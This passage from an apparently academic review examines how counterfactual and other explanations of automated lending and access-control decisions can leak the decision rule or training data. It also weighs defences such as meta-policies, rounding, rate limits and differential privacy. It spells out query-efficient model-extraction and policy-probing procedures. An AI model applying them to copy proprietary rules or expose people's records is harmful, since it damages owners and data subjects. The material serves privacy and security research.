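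Philosophers disagree about how much of this the owner owes each individual. Huang and Grote think justification concerns the use of a model as a whole. In their view, experts produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to assurance that it exists and meets proper standards. People may not need to understand a model's inner workings if it has a good enough record and its use is fair and legitimate. Muralidharan and Savulescu want the algorithm itself to help people understand why its decision is correct. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. Yaojun's case is a reason to tell individuals at least the purpose of the decisive factors, since he could not otherwise explain why the usual reasoning doesn't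 apply to him.

An owner can give reasons for a decision without publishing its formula. It could tell the requester at (5, 6) that it scores safeguards because weak ones have led to leaks, and summarise its evidence from past releases. It could add that a score of 8 would have been enough for this request. The requester would have a reason to assess and a condition to meet, but would still have to take the evidence on trust unless someone independent had examined it.

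## What decisions and explanations reveal about the rule

An owner who explains decisions with counterfactuals can keep the rule private only if true counterfactuals do not disclose it. In model extraction, someone collects the system's answers and builds a copy that imitates them. Success is usually measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same outcome as the original. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, distinguish fidelity from accuracy. A competitor who wants to sell a similar product needs an accurate copy, one that predicts repayment well, while someone planning a request needs a copy that also reproduces the original's mistakes.

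A copy can have high fidelity while capturing little of the rule. If requests were spread evenly over both scales of the toy rule, the system would accept a quarter of them without changes. A copy that never accepted anything would therefore agree with the system on whether to accept a request 75% of the time.

Outcomes give away information too, so a fair test of an explanation is how much it adds to them. In their survey of 25 attacks, Oksuz and colleagues express this marginal leakage as a difference:

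marginal leakage = M(*o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − M(*o*, *K*, *Q*)

Here *M* is the attack's success, such as its fidelity, *o* is the outcomes, *e* is the explanations, *K* is what the attacker already knows, and *Q* is the number of queries (requests) the attacker can make. Everything except *e* must be the same on both sides. One can also fix the fidelity and count how many queries the explanations save.

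### What outcomes reveal without an explanation

The toy rule accepts a request if 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10, and otherwise offers 2*a* − 10 if that is at least 2. Suppose two people request data with sensitivity *b* = 8. One has *a* = 7 and gets an offer of 4, and the other has *a* = 6 and gets an offer of 2. If the rule is linear and the system always offers the most it would accept, both offers lie on the decision boundary. The line through (7, 4) and (6, 2) is *b* = 2*a* − 10, so the two offers reveal the formula and its threshold.

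A third offer would test whether the rule is linear. If it is, someone with *a* = 6.5 should get an offer of 3. The minimum offer remains unknown until someone with *a* slightly below 6 is rejected, even though the line predicts an offer just under 2.

These offers reveal so much because the system calculates each one from the rule's numbers. A standard package of 4 for everyone who fell short would reveal far less, as would conditions stated in words. For example, when the language-model controller released patient data with a time limit, logging and a further approval, the engineer could infer that these conditions were enough together, but not whether each was necessary.

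An outcome can also reveal something about a third party. For example, if the household data box warns that a request will use up the privacy budget, the requester learns that the household has little of that budget left for anyone else.

A system that only accepts or refuses is harder to copy, but not by much if the rule is linear. With *a* fixed at 8, an attacker can try *b* = 5, then 7.5, then 6.25, halving the range each time. Ten answers locate the boundary to within 0.01, and ten more at another value of *a* give a second point on it. Lowd and Meek published a general version of this result in 2005, which Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) cite in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the precision, so ten times the precision takes only a few more queries.

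An attacker who cannot choose the requests still learns something from the answers. If a linear rule accepts (9, 6) but not (5, 6), it cannot accept (3, 6) either, because the outcome can change only once along a straight line. Otto and colleagues derive a formula for all the inputs whose outcomes can be inferred in this way from a given set of answers. A standard optimisation program can then check whether a planned request is one of these inputs.

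### Counterfactuals for a linear rule

For the rejected request (5, 6), the nearest accepted request by Euclidean distance was (7.4, 4.8), a change of +2.4 on *a* and −1.2 on *b*. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so this change is proportional to the rule's weights, 2 and −1. Putting the accepted request into the formula gives the threshold, 2 × 7.4 − 4.8 = 10. Anyone who knows that the rule is linear and how the owner measures distance can therefore work out the whole acceptance rule from one answer.

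When distance is the sum of the changes, the answer for the same request is "raise *a* to 8". This gives the attacker one point on the boundary, (8, 6), and a hint that *a* counts for at least as much as *b*, since otherwise a smaller change to *b* would have been enough. Many lines fit both facts. A counterfactual for (5, 2) would be (6, 2), and two points determine the line. But a counterfactual for (4, 6) would be (8, 6) again, so the attacker has to choose the requests well.

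Otto and colleagues prove how far this difference extends. All the points at a given Euclidean distance from a request form a circle, or a sphere when there are more features. The decision boundary touches it at one point, and only one straight boundary can touch it there without cutting through. With the sum of the changes, the shape is a diamond, and many different lines can touch a diamond at its corner. The mathematical condition is whether the distance is differentiable, meaning that the shape has no corners or edges. For a linear rule with *p* features, these numbers of queries are enough to recover the boundary exactly:

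| Counterfactual | Smooth distance, such as Euclidean | Distance with corners, such as the sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | *p* + 1 |
| Robust (stays valid within a known margin) | 1, plus 1 plain outcome | *p* + 1, plus *p* + 1 plain outcomes |

With 20 features, an attacker would need one counterfactual in the first case and 21 in the second. The first of the 21 shows the direction in which the owner's method moves requests. The attacker then builds 20 starting points around that direction, asks for a counterfactual for each, and solves the resulting equations. If the first guesses lie exactly on the boundary, the attack can take up to 2*p* − 1 counterfactuals.

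Wachter and colleagues recommended measuring distance as a sum of scaled changes. This distance has corners, which also happens to make a linear rule harder to copy.

In the table, robust counterfactuals appear to require twice as many queries from an attacker, and Otto and colleagues describe them as an additional level of privacy. In practice they may add almost no work for the attacker, because a refused applicant learns the plain outcome anyway. Even if the attacker does not know the robustness margin, a counterfactual based on a smooth distance still reveals the weights, and a few accept-or-refuse answers would then be enough to locate the threshold.

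These proofs assume that every feature can be any number and that the owner always returns the exact nearest point. Real applications include categories such as housing type, and many methods return only an approximate nearest point. However, the results also cover logistic regression, a common scoring method that turns a linear score into a probability. Banks widely use linear models, partly because regulators want models that people can interpret, but these models are also among the easiest to copy.

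### Trees, forests and written policies

A decision tree asks a series of questions about single features, such as whether income is above £40,000. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, show how to rebuild a tree or a random forest exactly. Their attack treats the set of all possible inputs as a box:

1. Submit the point at the centre of the box and note the outcome.
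2. Ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the box.
3. If there is one, look at which features changed. Each new value marks a threshold in the tree, so cut the box there and start again with each part.
4. If there is none, every input in the box has the same outcome, and that part of the copy is complete.

In one example, two features each run from 0 to 1. The attack submits (0.5, 0.5) and receives (0.5, 0.4), so the tree has a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attack splits the square at that threshold and finds another in the upper part, at 0.7 on the first feature. An attacker who stops early still has a usable copy, because the attack assigns a provisional outcome to each new piece.

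In the worst case, if feature *i* has *sᵢ* thresholds, the attack may need 2 × (*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1)… − 1 queries. With five features and three thresholds each, the thresholds cut the space into 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, and the attack could need 2,047 queries to find and check them all. Someone who already knew the tree might need only 31 queries to confirm it. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that works by repeatedly dividing the space can guarantee a lower ratio of attack queries to confirmation queries.

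Actual trees were much easier to copy than this. On trees trained on income, credit, reoffending and student data, the attack typically needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier method that also aims for an exact copy. PathFinding doesn't use counterfactuals, but it needs the system to reveal which branch of the tree each input reaches. For random forests, tested on the reoffending data, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because many of the trees repeat one another.

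The attack requires a system that finds the nearest counterfactual within any box the attacker specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely do this. But a tool that let applicants set limits on what they could change, and then suggested the smallest change that would succeed, would come close. These features would make recourse advice more useful to honest applicants, and they would also let an attacker make the queries this method needs.

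Written access policies resemble small decision trees, and a few counterfactuals can expose most of a policy. The human resources manager who was refused access under the toy policy could receive three true counterfactuals that each change one attribute: she would have got access as an administrator, as an intern, or with low clearance. Together, these point to all three of the policy's rules. She still wouldn't know which of her other attributes each rule requires, but an attacker choosing which accounts to steal would already know to target interns first.

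### Neural networks

The early attacks produced approximate copies of neural networks. Aïvodji and colleagues trained small networks on three datasets and used DiCE to generate varied sets of counterfactuals. Their attacker submits a batch of inputs, collects the outcomes and counterfactuals, and trains a new network on all of them. With 1,000 queries, the copy of a network trained on the Adult income data reached a fidelity of about 94% if the attacker had realistic inputs to submit. Fidelity was about 93% if the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was, and about 85% if the attacker knew nothing about the population and submitted random inputs.

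Knowing the design of the original network made little difference to the attacker, but receiving several counterfactuals per query helped. Giving applicants different counterfactuals to choose from therefore also reveals more of the decision boundary to an attacker.

The toy rule illustrates a weakness in this method. If the attacker has the rejected request (5, 6) and its counterfactual (7.4, 4.8), a model trained to separate the two tends to put its boundary halfway between them, at about (6.2, 5.4). That point scores 7, while points on the true boundary score 10, because the counterfactual lies on the boundary and the original request is far from it. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) corrected this by submitting the counterfactual as a new request and asking for its counterfactual. The two counterfactuals lie just either side of the boundary, so the halfway point is close to the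 true boundary. For a linear rule and Euclidean distance, they proved that one such pair is enough to copy the rule exactly. On five datasets, their attack achieved the highest fidelity when queries were few.

DualCF depends on the owner also explaining favourable outcomes, as Wachter and colleagues had recommended. An owner could decline to do that, but the attack in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses counterfactuals only for refused cases. It trains the copy so that the copy's boundary passes through those counterfactuals, and it outperformed the 2020 attack on four real datasets.

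Unlike the attack on trees, these three attacks on neural networks don't certify that the copy is exact. Other explanations, such as gradients, can reveal more about a network than a counterfactual does. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as each feature changes. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which an attacker needed 10 gradients to produce a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 plain labels. Few applicants would want a list of gradients, though, so an owner has less reason to release them.

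### How much the explanation itself adds

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* takes the common view that explanations can make extraction much more effective.

That 2025 survey describes how an attacker can train the copy to match the original's explanations as well as its outcomes. But an attack that uses explanations may succeed for another reason, such as better-chosen queries.

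In the 2020 results, some of the apparent advantage of counterfactuals came from how well the copies were trained. When Aïvodji and colleagues trained copies on outcomes alone, these reached only 81% fidelity on the Adult data with 8,059 queries. On the reoffending data, the same 1,192 queries gave an outcome-only copy 71% fidelity with one network design and 85% when the attacker could pick the best of several. Wang and colleagues also found that the gaps between attacks shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough plain outcomes can train a good copy.

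A counterfactual mainly saves queries, since the owner has already searched for the boundary on the attacker's behalf. How many it saves depends on what the outcomes reveal. For the toy rule, an attacker who knows that the boundary is linear and chooses the requests well would need roughly this many answers:

| What the system returns | Answers needed to find the boundary |
|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | about 20, for two points to within 0.01 |
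| Modified offers | 2 |
| Counterfactuals, sum of the changes | 2 |
| Counterfactuals, Euclidean distance | 1 |

A counterfactual saves the attacker 18 or 19 requests if the system only accepts or refuses, but at most one if it already makes modified offers. Withholding explanations therefore does little to protect the rule when the system makes such offers.

Magara and colleagues measured the contribution of two other kinds of explanation, SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The team started from AUTOLYCUS, a 2024 attack that changes the features an explanation ranks as most important and submits the altered cases as new queries. They tested it on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model.

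A first test replaced the explanation's ranking with a random choice of features. If the ranking had helped, fidelity should have fallen, but on average it hardly changed. Fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with the SHAP ranking than with random choice, and 0.64 points lower with the LIME ranking.

LIME also sorts each numerical feature into ranges and returns the edges of the range that the case falls into. Using those edges to place new queries raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points in one instance. By default, the edges are quartiles of LIME's reference data and have nothing to do with the decision rule. The attack worked equally well when the attacker calculated quartiles from a separate sample of similar data. In some tests, one example of each outcome was enough.

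CUTPURSE, the attack built from these findings, requests no explanations, so withholding them would not have stopped it. It uses the attacker's own quartiles, a more varied set of queries and a search for the boundary between cases with different outcomes. Its average fidelity was 80.1%, compared with 76.3% for AUTOLYCUS with full LIME explanations.

The result is limited because the attacker had realistic data, knew what type of model to train, and received probabilities as well as outcomes. When the attacker's data covered only a minority of the possible outcomes, the service's own edges were better by 5.4 points on average. Magara and colleagues also did not test counterfactuals. Unlike quartiles, counterfactuals cannot be calculated from background data alone, because they depend on where the rule's boundary lies. The study is a good reason to demand a proper comparison before blaming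 an explanation for a leak, but it does not show that counterfactuals are harmless.

### One letter, many letters and thousands of requests

Attack studies often describe the attacker as having "black-box" access, which Oksuz and colleagues consider too vague. The same term covers a service that returns only a label and one that returns a label with a detailed explanation. They separate five ways of obtaining an explanation, which could arise in lending or access control as follows:

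| How the attacker gets the explanation | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The system returns it for the attacker's own request | A refused applicant receives a counterfactual |
| The attacker derives it from outcomes | Someone builds a rough copy and explains that |
| Another person's explanation is shared or stolen | Applicants post their letters online |
| The attacker has privileged access | An employee can inspect the model |
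| The owner publishes an explanation of the whole rule | A lender releases a simplified version of its model |

Most applicants have only one letter. In principle, one letter can disclose a linear rule, but only if the recipient knows the form of the rule, the distance measure and every input the lender used. A lender's letter is also likely to mention only one or two changes. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan knows one point on the boundary, for someone with their other characteristics. A US notice that gives only "income" as a reason does not disclose that point.

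One letter can still do harm without revealing the rule. If a requester learns that the same request would have passed for billing, they can falsely declare that purpose next time and get approved unless someone checks it. Fidelity doesn't measure this harm, because the requester needs only one way past the rule, not a copy of it.

A group of applicants can learn much more by pooling their letters. Suppose a lender uses a linear rule with 20 features and sends each refused applicant the nearest counterfactual. Twenty suitable points on the boundary determine the rule, so twenty applicants whose records differ enough could work it out together without any of them applying again. A credit advice website could also work it out by collecting its users' letters.

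The applicants would have to share their complete records with one another or with the website, because a target income marks a point on the boundary only in combination with the other 19 values. They would also need to know what the 20 features are. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers know the input format, which is reasonable for a commercial prediction service, but applicants often don't know it when a lender draws on a credit agency's files. In the EU, applicants could use their right of access to find out at least which of their data the lender used. If the lender retrained its model while the letters were arriving, the points would no longer all lie on the same boundary.

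Pooling isn't always an attack, since it can also expose unequal treatment such as the two thresholds described earlier.

The extraction experiments mostly assume an automated requester that can submit any input. A program could submit 1,000 invented applicants to an online tool that gives instant quotes, though a person could hardly apply for 1,000 loans. Aïvodji and colleagues note that their attacker can send all the queries in one batch or spread them over several accounts, and that so few queries are hard to tell from ordinary use.

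Access control limits this in a way the experiments do not reflect. In a hospital, requesters don't choose attributes such as their role, department and training, because the hospital records them. Under the toy rule, a requester with verified safeguards of *a* = 7 could vary *b* thousands of times and learn only that their limit is 4. To find the slope of the line, they would need a colleague with different safeguards, a second account or an upgrade to their own safeguards. Attributes that the requester only declares, such as purpose, don't provide this protection.

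Probing the household data box also changes its outcomes, because each approval uses up some of the privacy budget. An attacker could avoid this by submitting requests the box is likely to refuse, but would then learn mostly about refusals.

### Leakage of training data

Besides helping others copy the rule, which harms its owner, an explanation can expose the people whose records trained the model. The most direct way is to use one of those records as the counterfactual. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) warns that such explanations can breach privacy. A subtler attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This could be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data had been treated for the same illness. Training can push the decision boundary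 away from the records it uses, so an unusually distant counterfactual is some evidence that a record was among them. Oksuz and colleagues report mixed results for this method. In one test on home-equity loan data, an attack correctly identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it, but several tests on other datasets did little better than guessing. In a separate study of brain-activity recordings, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Even when an attack's average success is low, people with unusual records tend to be easier to identify.

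## Ways to limit what an explanation reveals

An owner can limit what its explanations reveal, to some requesters or to all of them, by leaving out some conditions, rounding the numbers, reusing a short list of explanations or restricting how often people may ask. Most of these measures make the explanation less useful to an honest requester, and some protect the decision rule much less than they seem to.

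### Feedback under a meta-policy

Access control researchers took up this problem thirteen years before counterfactual explanations were proposed. In *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004) presented Know, a system for giving refused users feedback while keeping the policy confidential. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this. They had in mind permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. Users can't predict these refusals, so they particularly need an explanation, but a full one could disclose the policy.

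Know represents the policy as an ordered binary decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order where every path ends in "allow" or "deny". When a request is refused, any path to "allow" is a possible explanation, because comparing it with the path the request followed shows which answers would have to change. A meta-policy, which sets who may see which parts of the access policy, removes some of these explanations. Cost functions then help pick the most relevant of the rest.

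Suppose a laboratory admits staff between 9 and 5, and at any hour if a supervisor is present. Someone who tries the door at 7 in the evening could come back in the morning or find a supervisor. If the laboratory doesn't want to advertise the exception, its meta-policy can hide it, so that the feedback mentions only the opening hours. That feedback is true, but the person might wait fourteen hours when phoning a supervisor would have been enough.

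A later system, CUE, brought similar feedback to XACML, a standard language for access policies, and separated the attributes that users can change from those they can't. Chowdary and Sural object that both systems must search the whole policy for an explanation, which is slow for large policies.

### A search through a policy tree

Their own system, EXTree, searches only the part of the policy near the point where the request failed. It works as follows:

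1. Arrange the policy as a tree. Each level tests one attribute, each branch is a possible value, and each leaf grants access.
2. Give every attribute a change cost. By default, this is 0 to 40 for conditions such as the time of day, 50 to 90 for facts about the user, and 80 to 100 for facts about the object.
3. When a request fails, record the deepest point it reached in the tree.
4. Search outwards from that point for a leaf. Moving up the tree is free. Moving down a branch that doesn't match the request adds the cost of changing that attribute.
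5. Skip any branch whose condition the meta-policy hides from this user, as if its cost were infinite.
6. Stop at fixed limits on the number of steps and changes, and return either the first route found or the cheapest.

For the human resources manager with medium clearance, lowering her clearance has a cost of 70 and moving to the finance department has a cost of 50, so a search for the lowest-cost change suggests the move. If the meta-policy hides the finance condition, the system suggests a lower clearance instead. The example depends heavily on these costs, and few people would find it easier to change departments than to give up some clearance. It also treats a finance manager with medium clearance as admitted, although none of the toy policy's three rules admits one. An owner would therefore need to check each suggestion against the actual policy before showing it to anyone.

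The arrangement of the tree strongly affects whether the search finds an explanation. Chowdary and Sural tested a synthetic policy with 1,000 rules. When they arranged the tree by entropy, as is standard for decision trees, the search found no explanation for any refusal within its limits. When they put the attributes that are hardest to change at the top, it found one for 95% of refusals, because the search then started among attributes that are easier to change. These explanations listed 3.6 changes on average. An explanation that long reveals several conditions at once, and few users could act on it. On a small healthcare policy, the average was 1.4 changes.

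They then hid a growing share of the synthetic policy's conditions, using the same hidden conditions for every user.

| Conditions visible | Refusals with an explanation | Average cost of the suggested changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 187 |
| 90% | 100% | 205 |
| 80% | 100% | 203 |
| 70% | 82% | 255 |
| 60% | 59% | 285 |
| 50% | 53% | 301 |
| 40% | 13% | 301 |
| 30% or less | 0% | – |

An owner with a policy like this could hide a fifth of the conditions and still explain every refusal, although the suggested changes would be slightly harder to make. If the owner hid more, the number of refusals that could be explained would fall quickly, because one hidden condition is enough to block a route. The exact percentages may not apply to other policies. An owner would choose which conditions to hide, and hiding one that hardly any route needs would barely affect the explanations.

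The test measured how many explanations survived but did not check how well the hidden conditions stayed secret. Suppose the toy policy's owner hides the condition that interns need medium clearance. When the system refuses an intern with low clearance, its explanation doesn't mention the condition. But if the system admits another intern who differs only in having medium clearance, comparing the two outcomes reveals it.

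Withholding advice can also reveal information. If the system had one message for "no change would help" and another for "we can't tell you what would help", the second would confirm that some undisclosed change would help. EXTree avoids this by returning the same empty result in both cases.

### Probing a confidential policy

Other researchers have studied what people can infer from repeated requests, mainly in systems that let requesters submit credentials. A credential is a signed statement that the system adds to its policy while it considers the request. In some policy languages, the statement can include a condition, which an attacker can use to ask a hidden question.

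Becker and Koleini (2011), in *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems*, describe a hospital where any adult can open a patient account and a certification service vouches for people's ages. Eve wants to know whether Bob is a patient, which is confidential. With the service's help, she obtains two credentials. The first certifies that Eve is over 18 if Bob is a patient. The second lets the hospital's records determine whether Bob is a patient. Eve submits both and asks to open an account, and the hospital agrees. She asks again with only the second, and the hospital refuses. The first credential must have made the difference, which is possible only if Bob is a patient.

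Eve needs both requests because, after the first alone, she could not rule out that the hospital had other evidence of her age. She never receives an explanation, so a meta-policy that controlled only the feedback would not have stopped her.

*Information Flow in Trust Management Systems* (Becker, 2012) describes a broader kind of meta-policy, which labels each policy statement with who may see it, each question with who may ask it, and each credential with who may submit it. EXTree's visibility settings correspond only to the labels on statements. The hospital could have stopped Eve by using the credential labels to refuse credentials that carry conditions, but honest users sometimes need such credentials to pass on authority.

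The two papers also define what it means to keep a fact hidden. Call two policies equivalent, written *A* ≡ *A*′, if their visible parts are the same and they give the same answer to every request the attacker is able to make. For a fact Φ about the policy *A*:

- Φ is detectable if it is true of every policy *A*′ with *A*′ ≡ *A*.
- Φ is opaque if it is false of at least one such policy.

In the hospital example, Bob is a patient in every policy that would have given Eve the same two answers, so Eve can detect that fact.

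A stricter standard, non-interference, requires that the hidden parts of a policy never affect any answer. Becker considers it too strict. In his example, a patient may read an item in their own medical record unless it contains confidential information about someone else, so the answer has to depend on whether it does. But because a refusal might have several other causes, the patient can't tell whether the item contains such information, and that fact stays opaque.

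An explanation could make the fact detectable at once, for example if the hospital added that the patient could have read the item had it not mentioned another person. The definitions can cover explanations if the explanation counts as part of the answer. Two policies are then equivalent only if they also give the same explanations, so the attacker has fewer policies to choose between.

Becker and Koleini produced the first procedure that always determines whether a given set of requests would expose a given fact. It works on policies written in Datalog, a simple logical language that underlies several policy languages. If the fact would stay hidden, or "opaque", the procedure constructs an alternative policy that would have given the same answers. A fact counts as opaque even if the only alternative is absurd, but an analyst who sees that alternative can conclude that an attacker would guess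 the truth anyway. The researchers' prototype could handle medium-sized problems, and its answers were only grants and refusals. Nobody appears to have run a comparable check on EXTree's feedback.

Becker also proposed changing the policy language so that whoever issues a statement controls who may use it. That would keep every fact opaque unless its issuer had released it. But Becker and Koleini point out that organisations often can't change the language of a system already in use.

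### Rounding the answer

A learned model may have no readable conditions to hide, but its owner can make the numbers in an explanation less precise. In the toy rule, the rejected request (5, 6) would have passed with *a* = 8. If the owner rounds such values up to the nearest multiple of 3, the requester is told that *a* = 9 would have been enough. This is true, but the requester aims one point too high. An observer who knows about the rounding learns only that the threshold for *a* when *b* = 6 is above 6 and at most 9.

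The owner has to round the target up. If the true target were 7, rounding to the nearest multiple of 3 would give 6, and a requester who reached 6 would not get the outcome promised in the letter. The extra margin also helps if the owner later tightens the rule, but with wider steps the requester may have to exceed the true target by more. With steps of 3, the stated target could be almost 3 points too high.

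Rounding works much less well against someone who can ask many times. A requester with *a* = 5 who tries different values of *b* gets these answers:

| Sensitivity requested (*b*) | *a* actually needed | Target in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.1 | 6.05 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 8.1 | 9.05 | 10 (the top of the scale) |

The stated target jumps exactly where the true one crosses a multiple of 3. The jumps at *b* = 2 and *b* = 8 therefore show that (6, 2) and (9, 8) are on the decision boundary. The line through these points, *b* = 2*a* − 10, is the rule. Finding both jumps to within 0.01 would take about 20 requests, the same as copying the rule from plain acceptances and refusals. Rounding therefore removes the advantage that counterfactuals gave the attacker, but adds no further protection.

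The rounded explanations still reveal more than plain outcomes in one respect. If the system verifies each requester's safeguards, someone with *a* = 5 can't test what would happen at 6 or 9, but they can learn it from the explanations.

The owner would also have to round its modified offers, since each one is a point on the boundary. At (7, 8), rounding down to a multiple of 3 would give the requester 3 instead of 4.

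### A short list of explanations

Another option is to write a fixed number of explanations and give each refused person the most suitable one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, use such a limit to balance transparency against the protection of trade secrets. They note that without a limit, someone could impersonate applicants with different features and reconstruct the whole decision rule.

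In the toy example, an owner might use only two explanations, "(9, 6) would pass" and "(10, 8) would pass". Both requests score 12, above the threshold of 10, so they don't show where the boundary is. If the owner used (8, 6) and (10, 10) instead, anyone who knew that both points were exactly on the boundary could draw the line through them. For a simple rule, a short list of explanations protects the owner only if its points are well inside the accepted region.

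Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez ask which explanations a lender should put on the list if applicants respond to them. Each refused applicant receives one, and changes their circumstances to match if the cost to them is no greater than the benefit. The lender wants the list *A*, with at most *k* explanations, that maximises its expected profit:

*u*(π, *A*) = Σₓ *P*(*x* | π, *A*) π(*x*) (*P*(repay | *x*) − *γ*)

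Here *x* is a combination of features, and *P*(*x* | π, *A*) is the share of applicants who have that combination after responding. π is the decision rule, with π(*x*) = 1 meaning acceptance, and *γ* is the repayment probability at which a loan breaks even.

Finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove this by showing that any efficient method would also efficiently solve set cover, the problem of covering a whole collection of items with as few of the available groups as possible. The two problems are similar because a good list must put an explanation within reach of as many refused applicants as possible. Checking every list is impractical because there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 explanations from 200 candidates.

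A simple method always earns the lender at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible profit. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever explanation raises profit the most. The guarantee holds because each addition raises profit by less as the list grows.

In experiments on LendingClub loans, with 400 combinations of features and 20 explanations, this method earned the lender more than giving no explanations or giving each applicant the easiest one to follow. The lender kept a clear advantage even when many applicants saw a second explanation from the list and followed whichever suited them better. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez measured profit but did not test whether anyone could rebuild the rule. Applicants who pooled all their letters would learn of at most 20 accepted combinations from the explanations, though they would also know their own outcomes.

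The lender's list of explanations isn't necessarily good for applicants. Of the explanations an applicant would be willing to follow, the lender gives the one that most improves their chance of repaying. It may require more effort than another that would also get them the loan. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that applicants improve more this way and are probably better off in the long run. On credit card data, the most profitable list also contained no explanations for people over 60 until the researchers required some for every age group.

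They also let the lender choose the decision rule and the list together. The best rule then refuses some applicants who would be profitable to accept, because a refusal with the right explanation would lead them to become even safer borrowers. These applicants receive a true explanation of how to succeed, but the lender refused them partly to make them change.

### Improvement and gaming

These results also bear on one of the main reasons for secrecy, the fear that people will game a rule they understand. Disclosure can lead people to make changes that benefit both them and the rule's owner. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez describe a bank that tells a customer she would get a loan if she cut her credit card debt by 20%. She pays the debt down, saves on interest and becomes more likely to repay the new loan.

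But she could also move the debt to a relative's card, which would make her record look the same without making her a safer borrower. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez leave this out of their calculation by assuming that people with the same features are equally likely to repay, however they came by those features. They acknowledge the assumption and cite an argument that separating improvement from gaming requires knowing what causes repayment. Their work shows that a lender profits from explanations if applicants really improve, but not how many would.

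### Rate limits and noise

Limiting the number of requests is the simplest defence against an attacker who needs thousands of them. Oksuz and colleagues find that such limits slow attacks, but an attacker can spread requests over several identities. No limit can protect a linear rule if one exact counterfactual is enough to copy it. Rate limits probably work better inside a hospital or company, where each account belongs to a known employee, than on a public website. They don't prevent an attacker from using explanations that applicants have shared or someone has stolen.

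Adding random noise to explanations can also make them false, which is a more basic problem. Suppose the owner adds noise to the target of 8 and tells the requester at (5, 6) that *a* = 7.4 would have been enough. But at (7.4, 6), the system would offer 4.8. A requester who did the work to raise *a* to 7.4 would have good reason to complain.

Noise also tends to average out. If each answer has independent noise, the average of 100 answers to the same question has a tenth of the error of a single answer. The owner can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same request, but an attacker can submit many slightly different requests instead.

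Small changes to explanations may not hinder an attacker, even one who does not use averaging. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment on image classifiers in which altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Defences worked better in a study of attacks that try to identify people in the training data. Trimming, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. An owner therefore needs to test a defence against the particular attack it is meant to stop.

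Protecting the outcome doesn't protect the explanation. One defence disguises a model's confidence scores so that they no longer show who was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested this defence and found that attacks using explanations still worked well, because the defence left the explanations unchanged.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the household data box uses for meter readings, is a more exact way to add noise. A procedure *M* that learns from a dataset satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results:

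Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so someone who sees the result can learn very little about whether that person was in the data. The guarantee also covers anything calculated from the result alone, including explanations based only on a differentially private model.

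Differential privacy protects the records used to learn a decision rule, but it does not keep the rule secret. If an owner had used it to learn the toy rule from thousands of past requests, the owner could publish the formula 2*a* − *b* ≥ 10 in full without breaking the guarantee. As Oksuz and colleagues note, attackers can still copy a differentially private model. The guarantee also does not cover new applicants, whose data were never in the training set.

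The noise may still make copying harder in practice. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding noise when training the model, the program that generates counterfactuals (the explainer), or both. It used one dataset for predicting whether house prices are above or below the median, and another for predicting from brain activity whether people's eyes are open or closed. The attacker submitted between 50 and 1,000 random inputs, received outcomes and counterfactuals, and trained a copy. The noise settings were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with higher numbers meaning more noise.

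On the housing data, with an ordinary model, the strongest noise in the explainer had these effects:

| | No noise | Noise of 0.9 in the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy agrees with the model, 50 queries | 70% | 50% |
| Copy agrees with the model, 1,000 queries | 80% | 72% |
| Average rise in the probability of the desired outcome | 48.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Error score for realism (lower is better) | 0.113 | 1.116 |

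The noise stopped an attacker with 50 queries, who was right about half the time, no better than guessing, but an attacker with 1,000 queries lost only 8 points. With the noise, the changes described in the counterfactuals raised the probability of the desired outcome by only 5.5 points. Changes that small will rarely alter the outcome, so most of these statements would no longer be true counterfactuals. They also looked much less like real cases.

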